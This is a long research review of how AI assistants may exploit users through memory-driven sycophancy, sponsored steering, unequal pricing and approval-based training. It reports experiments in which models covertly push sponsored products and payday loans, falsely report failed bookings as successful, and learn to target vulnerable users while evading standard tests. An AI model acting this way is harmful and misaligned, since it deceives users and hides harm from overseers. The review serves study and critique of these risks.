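In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory makes a model more likely to adopt a user's mistaken views. They used artificial conversations in which a user expressed a misconception or defended an immoral act, then asked the model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. GPT-5.2 switched from a correct moral answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from a system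 called Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The model may have taken notes about a user's moral views as a request to answer according to those views, which makes less sense for a question about chemistry.

The rate of wrong moral answers with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user in the conversation admitted the mistake. Bensal and colleagues also reduced sycophancy by having the system store the assistant's side of the conversation too, or by storing a summary of the whole exchange. Much of the problem seems fixable without giving up memory.

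A model's score also depends on the test. GPT-5.2 did badly on moral questions when given Mem0's notes, but in *PersistBench* (2026) it had the lowest rate of memory-induced sycophancy of the models tested. An agent's warmth also affects how sycophantic it is. When Kirk and colleagues moved their steering vector from its coldest to its warmest setting, using a wider range than in the trial, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%.

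### Attachment as a lever

Whoever controls an agent could exploit users' attachment by changing its purpose once people trust it. A company could offer honest advice for six months and then start taking commissions, and its users might trust the paid recommendations as much as the earlier ones. The trials support the early steps of this scenario, since they found that closeness grows with repeated conversation and attachment grows with a warm manner. Companies can encourage both. Over the five days of the DeepMind trial, people also became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, whichever version they used.

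Neither trial showed that attachment makes people accept bad advice. The DeepMind chatbot wasn't selling anything, and the researchers tested people's acceptance of impossible suggestions only once, so they can't tell whether five days of conversation made anyone less critical. The goodbye experiments do show that people can be kept in a conversation against their wishes, but the tactic worked even on people who had little history with the chatbot.

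The finding that exposure mattered more than personal data is only partly reassuring. If people grow close to an agent that remembers nothing, deleting its memory won't protect them from a company that abuses their trust. Limits on how the agent behaves and whom it may take money from would protect them better. Personal data could still help a company decide when to use that trust.

Users could become even easier to influence if they stop asking other people for advice, because they would lose the second opinions that might expose a bad recommendation. After five days, participants in the DeepMind trial were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people had fallen in the control and memory groups, but not in the survey group. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show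 that the conversations caused the decline.

### From five days to a year

A trial that lasts five days can miss changes that take weeks to appear. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the clearest rise in sadness at parting came in the fourth week. By its last session, the DeepMind memory chatbot had at most 80 minutes of earlier conversation to draw on, whereas an assistant used for a year might have hundreds of chats. Both trials paid people to return, so neither can show who would have kept returning without payment. A small trial would probably also miss rare harms. If a problem affected one user in 1,000, there would be a 72% chance that nobody in a group of 330 had it.

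Spending more time with an AI companion doesn't necessarily produce dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The study with the longest follow-up is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later. But people who had confided more at the start did not go on to use chatbots more intensively, after accounting for their initial use. This fits the trials, in which exposure mattered more than personal data.

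Continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, apparently because heavy users spent less time with other people. However, Zhang and colleagues did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, and they measured use, time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. Loneliness may therefore have led people to use the chatbot, rather than chatbot use making them lonely. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the follow-up, and their experiences over the year may have differed from those of the people who did.

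## Can an AI assistant steer what people buy and what they pay?

The chatbots in the longer trials weren't selling anything, but some widely used assistants now carry advertising. In experiments where researchers told a chatbot to promote certain products, it strongly influenced what people chose, and telling people about the sponsorship did little to prevent this. These experiments show that an assistant could steer purchases this way, but not that ChatGPT does, and OpenAI says it keeps advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers. Much less is known about whether assistants affect the prices people pay.

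### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began showing advertisements to American ChatGPT users on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By 11 August, it had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced a launch in 31 European countries later that month. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the service covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after the American launch.

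Adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, may see an advertisement below an answer, labelled as sponsored. Plus and Pro subscribers see none. People on the Free plan can turn advertisements off, but then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

To advertise in ChatGPT, a company supplies a headline, a short description, a picture, a link and "context hints" that describe conversations where its product might be relevant. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model uses several turns of the conversation to work out what the user wants. If several advertisements fit, OpenAI runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*.

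A simplified example of such an auction, with invented numbers, shows what personal data can change. When someone asks for a recipe, a cookware company bids $5 per click and a meal-kit company bids $3. The system scores the meal kit's relevance at 0.8 and the cookware's at 0.4. Multiplying bids by relevance gives the meal kit 2.4 and the cookware 2.0, so the meal kit wins. The meal-kit company pays $2.50 per click, the lowest bid that would have matched the cookware company's score.

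Now suppose the user's past chats mention moving into an empty flat. The system raises the cookware's relevance to 0.6, which lifts its score to 3.0. The cookware company wins and pays $4 per click. The user may well get a more useful advertisement, and OpenAI earns more. OpenAI's real formula may differ.

Advertisers can also ask OpenAI to optimise for "conversions", such as purchases, instead of views or clicks. This creates an incentive to show ads to people who are likely to buy, at moments when they are likely to do so. Most persuasion experiments left out this kind of targeting.

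### What the advertising system knows

Users can turn personalisation off, which changes how OpenAI picks advertisements but does not remove them. The table is based on the help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| Information | Personalisation off | Personalisation on |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Used | Used |
| General location and language | Used | Used |
| Past chats and memory | Not used | May be used, unless the user turns this off separately |
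| Earlier reactions to advertisements | Not used | May be used |

OpenAI's advertisements in the European Economic Area and Switzerland were not personalised at first. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reported that the company had promised a prompt that would let users opt in to personalisation. The existence of both personalised and unpersonalised versions may explain why some press descriptions conflict. For example, Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that the choice of advertisements did not depend on past chats or memories, which is true only of the unpersonalised version.

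Digiday reported that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to personalise advertisements with data from advertisers for users who consent. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* noted that the policy doesn't specify which kinds of purchase data OpenAI receives. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that companies can also upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers and limit a campaign to those people. OpenAI recommends lists of at least 100,000 users and does not let advertisers see or select individuals from a list.

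OpenAI does not give advertisers anyone's chats, memories or name. That protects users' privacy, but a company can still exploit what somebody confided without reading it if the advertising system uses it to target the company's ads. Advertisers may also add tracking codes to their links, so a lender that ran a separate campaign for conversations about missed payments could guess why a visitor had come. OpenAI says it has safeguards against very narrow targeting.

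The sleepless woman probably wouldn't see a supplement advertisement below her question, because OpenAI does not allow advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. This rule depends on software recognising such conversations. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a language model can do this reliably across billions of personal questions. OpenAI's help page also leaves open whether a remark about sleep or rent could influence an advertisement in a later conversation about something else.

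### The promise about answers

OpenAI's main promise is that advertisements do not influence what ChatGPT tells people. The company says that advertising runs on separate systems, and that ChatGPT cannot see an advertisement unless the user shares it. If this is true, ChatGPT can't praise a sponsored product in the user's own words, as the assistant in the first example did with the woman.

Outsiders would struggle to confirm this without seeing the system's instructions and logs. The separation also covers only the answer, not the advertisement. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI could automatically change headlines, translate text and adjust links to make advertisements more relevant. That gives OpenAI some control over what an advertisement says as well as who sees it.

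In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust and that users rarely dismissed them. These results suggest that the advertisements did not annoy users much, but stable trust does not rule out influence. In the stock-picking experiment, tailoring changed people's rankings without changing how trustworthy they found the AI.

Google put advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a marketing guide, reports that Google and Microsoft draw the advertisements in their AI products from campaigns that advertisers already run, while Perplexity, an AI search company, has stopped carrying advertisements. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertisements.

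Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose which posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Someone who discusses hiking with the assistant could see advertisements for boots in their feed the next day.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot that has favourites

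*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when advice and advertising are no longer separate. In the experiment, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it.

Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, the software returned the five closest matches and picked one at random to be the sponsored book. Someone who ignored the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

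| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

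To measure detection, the researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually named sponsored books.

Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference, but conversation alone made little, since the neutral chatbot did not significantly outperform the search page. ChatGPT's current advertisements are closer to the neutral chatbot than to the persuasive one, although they appear below the answer rather than first in a list of recommendations.

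The chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all the sponsored books. They also wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an alternative, and they often added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives more in these ways. Tailoring the description to the reader also predicted a sponsored choice, but less strongly. Salvi and colleagues did not randomise these tactics, so readers who were easy to persuade may have prompted more of them. The result still suggests that a regulator who checked only an assistant's claims about sponsored products could miss much of the steering.

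The labels performed poorly, but the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to a very small increase. The researchers also tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so differences between the two groups of participants could have affected the comparison.

After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. That is possible, but most people took $1 over a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have wanted their choice very much. All the books on offer matched the request fairly closely, which made it easy to switch between them and limited the harm. When the researchers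 revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, including the group that had seen labels throughout.

This experiment measured how well a chatbot could steer people's choices, but it didn't test how much a profile of each person would help. The sponsored books were chosen at random, and the chatbot knew only what people told it in a short conversation. A company that matched products to people might steer them more effectively.

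### Flights, and who looks able to pay

In the book experiment, the chatbots had clear instructions to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between models when the instruction was only a suggestion.

In one study, researchers gave 23 models the role of an assistant on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at roughly twice the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

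The request also contained clues about the customer's circumstances, such as their occupation. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The customers hadn't asked for a flight that matched their income, and the better-off ones got nothing for the extra $700, though a considerate travel agent might make a similar distinction because that sum matters less to a rich customer.

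When a customer asked to book a particular flight, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. In these cases, the models failed to say that the alternative was sponsored 65% of the time on average, and left out its price 21% of the time. They did not invent facts about it.

Instructing models to serve only the customer did not reliably solve the problem. Several models recommended the expensive flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often when given any instruction about whose interests to serve, including that one. An operator would therefore need to test its own assistant rather than rely on such an instruction.

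### Can users protect themselves with a better question?

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten models with downloadable weights. They then added a customer request of about 30 tokens, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Recommendations of the expensive flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models, and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

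The request for a table also told the models to choose by price, although the paper's title attributes the result mostly to the table. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, brought the rate down to 2.4% for the downloadable models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser lowered it only to 20.1%. The experiment shows that customers can avoid the steering when they can state exactly what they want as a rule. Someone asking which treatment might help with poor sleep has no such rule, and a table would not help if the assistant left out the $10 product.

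In tests of GPT-3.5, Maier and colleagues also varied the customer's wealth and the site's commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of expensive recommendations by at most 7 points, but raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

The exact rates in such tests are uncertain because they depend on which language model grades the replies. For the same thousand replies, the rate was 47% with one grader and 71% with another. The effect of the table request, however, hardly depended on the grader. The study did not include any Claude, Gemini, Grok or GPT-5 models, and newer models may respond differently to both the sponsorship and the request.

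The most worrying test paired a customer in financial distress with an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short loans at very high interest. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended a payday lender 71% of the time. In the repeat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials, and the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000.

Those last figures come from a search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also count a reply that warned against such loans. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put the error below 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate several times higher. The result is still worrying for someone like the sleepless woman, because customers in trouble are less likely to ask for a comparison table, and the harm here comes from the type of product rather than the choice of brand.

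### Investment advice with a right answer

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a financial choice in which one option was always better, unlike a choice between novels, which has no objectively right answer.

Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same invented share index. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%. The first fund is better for someone investing 50 units at a time (48 × 0.91 = 43.7 against 44 × 0.97 = 42.7), while the second is better for someone investing 80 (71.0 against 71.8). The index multiplies both figures equally, so its movements don't change which fund is better.

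Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. Others could exchange up to ten messages with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which was given the amount they were investing and instructions to promote one of the funds.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
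| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid to promote a fund | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The same chatbot could therefore correct a common mistake or cause it, depending on one line of its instructions. It was more persuasive than the human advisers both when correcting the mistake and when causing it. In a smaller test, people who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but were still less persuasive.

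People who talked to the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but knowing this made no detectable difference. The disclosure did not identify which fund would earn the bonus, but real disclosures are often no clearer. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment did identify the promoted product, and they still had little effect. Together, these results suggest that disclosure is weak protection, at least for people who have already decided to ask the assistant for help.

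Greubel and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Werner and colleagues and by Zac and Gal, in which conversational AI changed people's preferences and spending. *Ads that Talk Back*, an earlier test of advertisements inside a chatbot's answers, provides weaker evidence that people don't notice such steering.

These experiments show that an assistant can steer purchases with very little personal data, though none compared a chatbot that had a profile of the customer with one that didn't. As in the political experiments, a capable model with a commercial goal may not need much more data.

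### Do companies charge people different prices?

An assistant can change what people pay, without changing any prices, by choosing which products to recommend. For example, it could recommend a $1,300 flight to customers who seem rich and a $600 flight to those who seem poor. The result resembles personalised pricing, which means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. Official inquiries have found this kind of steering more often than personalised pricing.

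The European Commission published a study in 2018 in which testers visited 160 shopping sites in eight countries. About three-fifths of the sites changed the order of their offers based on information about the visitor. But when testers compared identical products, prices differed in only 6% of cases, and the typical difference was below 2%. The study is old, and it could detect only the differences that its testers' profiles triggered.

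Investigators have since found clearer cases. Consumer authorities in the EU found that the dating app Tinder had personalised its prices, partly by age, without telling users. In January 2025 the FTC reported early findings from documents it had demanded from firms that sell pricing tools. These firms had at least 250 clients, and their tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The FTC used hypothetical examples, so its report showed what the tools could do but not how often shops used them to charge someone more.

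Charging customers different prices for the same product doesn't prove that a company has used personal data. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative reported that more than 400 volunteers had checked prices for the same groceries in the same stores through the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said these were random price tests that used no personal data, and it ended them that month. To tell a random test from a personalised price, auditors would have to check whether the same kinds of people kept paying more.

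None of these inquiries examined an AI agent that set prices using what someone had told it. OpenAI's account of its advertising covers which advertisements people see, but not what the products cost. Google came closer in January 2026, when it announced a test of Direct Offers, which lets retailers show a special discount in AI Mode, its conversational search, to shoppers who seem ready to buy. Shoppers not offered the discount face a higher price than those who are, although this differs from raising the price for a person who sounds desperate.

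A seller could set prices based on what people tell an assistant without the assistant's help. In a hypothetical case, a plumbing company could run one ad campaign in ChatGPT conversations about burst pipes and another in conversations about planned renovations. Tracking codes in the ads' links would show which campaign had brought each visitor, and the company's website could quote higher prices to visitors from the burst-pipe campaign. An audit of the assistant alone could miss this.

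### When agents bargain for both sides

Prices could also come to depend on whose agent negotiates better. If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a used bicycle and the seller would accept $60, any price in between leaves both better off. A seller's agent with access to the buyer's limit could hold out for $99. The buyer's agent therefore has to hide facts such as the buyer's budget from the seller's agent, even though it needs those facts to be useful.

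Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models bargain over real consumer products. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget, but neither could see the other's figure. Stronger models got better prices in both roles. Some buyers' agents agreed to pay more than their budget, and those with generous budgets tended to settle too early, which cost their users money even though the seller's agent could not see the budget.

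In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had versions of Claude buy and sell 69 employees' second-hand belongings for them. Each employee received $100 to spend. People with the stronger model did better by a few dollars per item on average, but those with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The participants were colleagues trading cheap items, and the agents had no instructions to exploit anyone.

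Both experiments tested differences in the agents' ability more than differences in what they knew. Neither gave one side's agent a long record of the other side's private conversations. A shop would have that advantage if it ran both the assistant a customer confides in and the agent that sets the price.

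## Can an AI learn to exploit vulnerable users without being told to?

In the book and flight experiments, researchers told the chatbots what to promote. Training that rewards a model for pleasing users could produce similar behaviour without such instructions. In simulations, models trained this way learned to deceive users and to single out vulnerable ones. Evidence from deployed products shows that they flatter users, but not that they target vulnerable ones.

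### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers often refine a chatbot through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, each reply gets a score, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores often come from paid raters or from reward models that imitate them. Users can also provide scores for free by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, sending a heart or simply continuing the conversation.

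These scores measure approval, not the quality of the advice. If the sleepless woman presses thumbs down when the model warns her about wine and thumbs up when it agrees with her, the next round of training will make agreement more likely. A model can raise its score by giving better advice or by influencing the person who judges it, and training reinforces both.

Models can also learn to fool paid raters. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves, which lets a model learn tricks that work on particular people.

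### Changing what people want

Researchers first studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose the posts or articles that people see. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a system that earns a reward for each click. Let A be the article it recommends, S its record of the user's recent clicks, R the reward, and θ the user's real tastes, which the system can't observe. The system is meant to earn rewards through the route Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ, in which the user likes the article and clicks on it. It can also earn them through Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁, in which the article changes the user's tastes and the new tastes produce more clicks later.

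Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this second route "user tampering". By their definition, a system does this if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change users' tastes. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend manipulation.

They then trained a system to recommend 30 political articles in a row to simulated users. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side would make users more loyal to their own. The system learned to work out which side a user was on, show mostly the opposing side's articles for a while even though they got few clicks, and then switch to the user's own side. It didn't do this to centrists, whose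 tastes it couldn't change.

A much simpler policy got about as many clicks by trying sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with the most successful one. So the system learned to polarise its simulated users even though this gained it few extra clicks. But the researchers had built the polarising effect into those users, so the simulation shows that a learning system can discover such an effect but doesn't measure how strong it is in real people.

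### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Another model generated roughly 130,000 opening situations, and language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

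| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error, which users couldn't see | Falsely report success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as gambling | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Nudge the user towards the risk |
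| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour increased within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery addiction who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing.

At first, harmful replies could win approval from every simulated user. This was unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, since many people would rate honest advice more highly. The researchers therefore made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage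 harmful behaviour in that group while treating the others appropriately.

The model could learn to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the two groups' profiles differed only in whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue. The model learned to target the right group faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. In another version, the two groups had identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Removing sensitive facts from a profile may therefore offer little protection, because a model can use any other clue that correlates with vulnerability.

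### Why exploiting a few users pays

An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this pattern. Suppose 98 of every 100 users rate honest advice at 8 out of 10 and harmful encouragement at 2. The other two rate honest advice at 4 and harmful encouragement at 9.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | (98 × 2 + 2 × 9) / 100 = 2.14 |
| Advises everyone honestly | (98 × 8 + 2 × 4) / 100 = 7.92 |
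| Advises 98 honestly and encourages two | (98 × 8 + 2 × 9) / 100 = 8.02 |

The highest-scoring policy beats complete honesty by only 0.10 points on average, so a company watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the difference. But for the two vulnerable users, harmful encouragement raises the rating from 4 to 9. If such users were rarer, the model would have fewer examples to learn from, but the highest-rated reply for each of them would stay the same.

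The model also has to recognise these users. If it estimates the chance that a user is vulnerable as q, honest advice earns 8 − 4q on average and harmful encouragement earns 2 + 7q. Encouragement earns more once q exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. Without any information about a user, q is 2%, so the model earns the most by giving everyone honest advice.

Now suppose that 90% of vulnerable users mention being lonely, but only 1% of other users do. Among 10,000 users, 180 vulnerable people and 98 others would mention it. A user who mentioned loneliness would then have a 65% chance of being vulnerable, high enough for exploitation to earn more than honesty. If 5% of other users mentioned loneliness, the chance would be only 27%, and honesty would still earn more. Detailed personal data can therefore make it profitable to exploit people whom a less informed model would treat well.

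### Tests and remedies that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained only on gameable users. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. These tests use general questions, which don't include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

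The researchers added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy-style chats. They did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might conclude that the problem had gone away.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced harm, but sometimes made the harm harder to detect. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead raised doubts about the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

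Reading a model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence that the model had any intention, good or bad.

### Training to win customers and votes

Companies and campaigns might train a model on sales or votes instead of ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two versions of sales pitches for real electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version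 that most of this audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs, and the first measures simulated customers' preferences rather than purchases. In the first run, these customers preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points more than an even split, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. With the second training method, the gain was 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches for every 1,000.

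The table matches each gain with the change in harmful content from the same run. In all but the first row, the model also learned from the audience's comments.

| Task and model | Gain over an even split, in points | Misleading content, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama (winning versions only) | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
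| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The strongest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled even though the models were instructed to be truthful. But Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing, so deception doesn't seem to explain every trained model's success.

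El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches. These participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to people's preferences. But the whole audience saw the same messages, so this experiment is evidence about deception, not targeting.

A developer could also train a model directly on persuasive writing. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested this on 835 Americans who read short texts about ten political issues. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 modified to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites until it would comply with requests to be persuasive. Further training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in people's opinions by 73%, a modest effect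 of 0.30 standard deviations. A third stage, which taught the model to prefer stronger arguments, had no detectable further effect.

Feedback may still be harmful. The third stage reused arguments from the second, so it gave the model little new information, whereas Williams and colleagues collected fresh reactions to each new version of their model. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study found that rewarding persuasive replies made open models more persuasive.

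### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In its longer account, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the company's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because users had reacted well.

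In this episode, as in the simulations, approval rose as advice got worse, and standard tests missed the change. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also didn't report that the model treated vulnerable users differently. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who went further than the company and called using thumbs-up data at all "risky".

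### Do the simulations apply to real products?

One objection is that Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides evidence that real users sometimes do. The researchers used Claude to classify more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations, looking for ones in which the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than average.

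Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. Training on such ratings would therefore discourage harms that users notice, but could encourage less obvious ones. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and the study couldn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

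In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. That is well below the 2% in the simulation, and not everyone in a crisis would reward bad advice. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 300,000 such conversations to learn from daily.

Another objection is that the models were small. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models. Even the largest of these, with 27 billion parameters, is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A more capable model might recognise vulnerable users more easily, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. The simulations don't show which effect would be larger.

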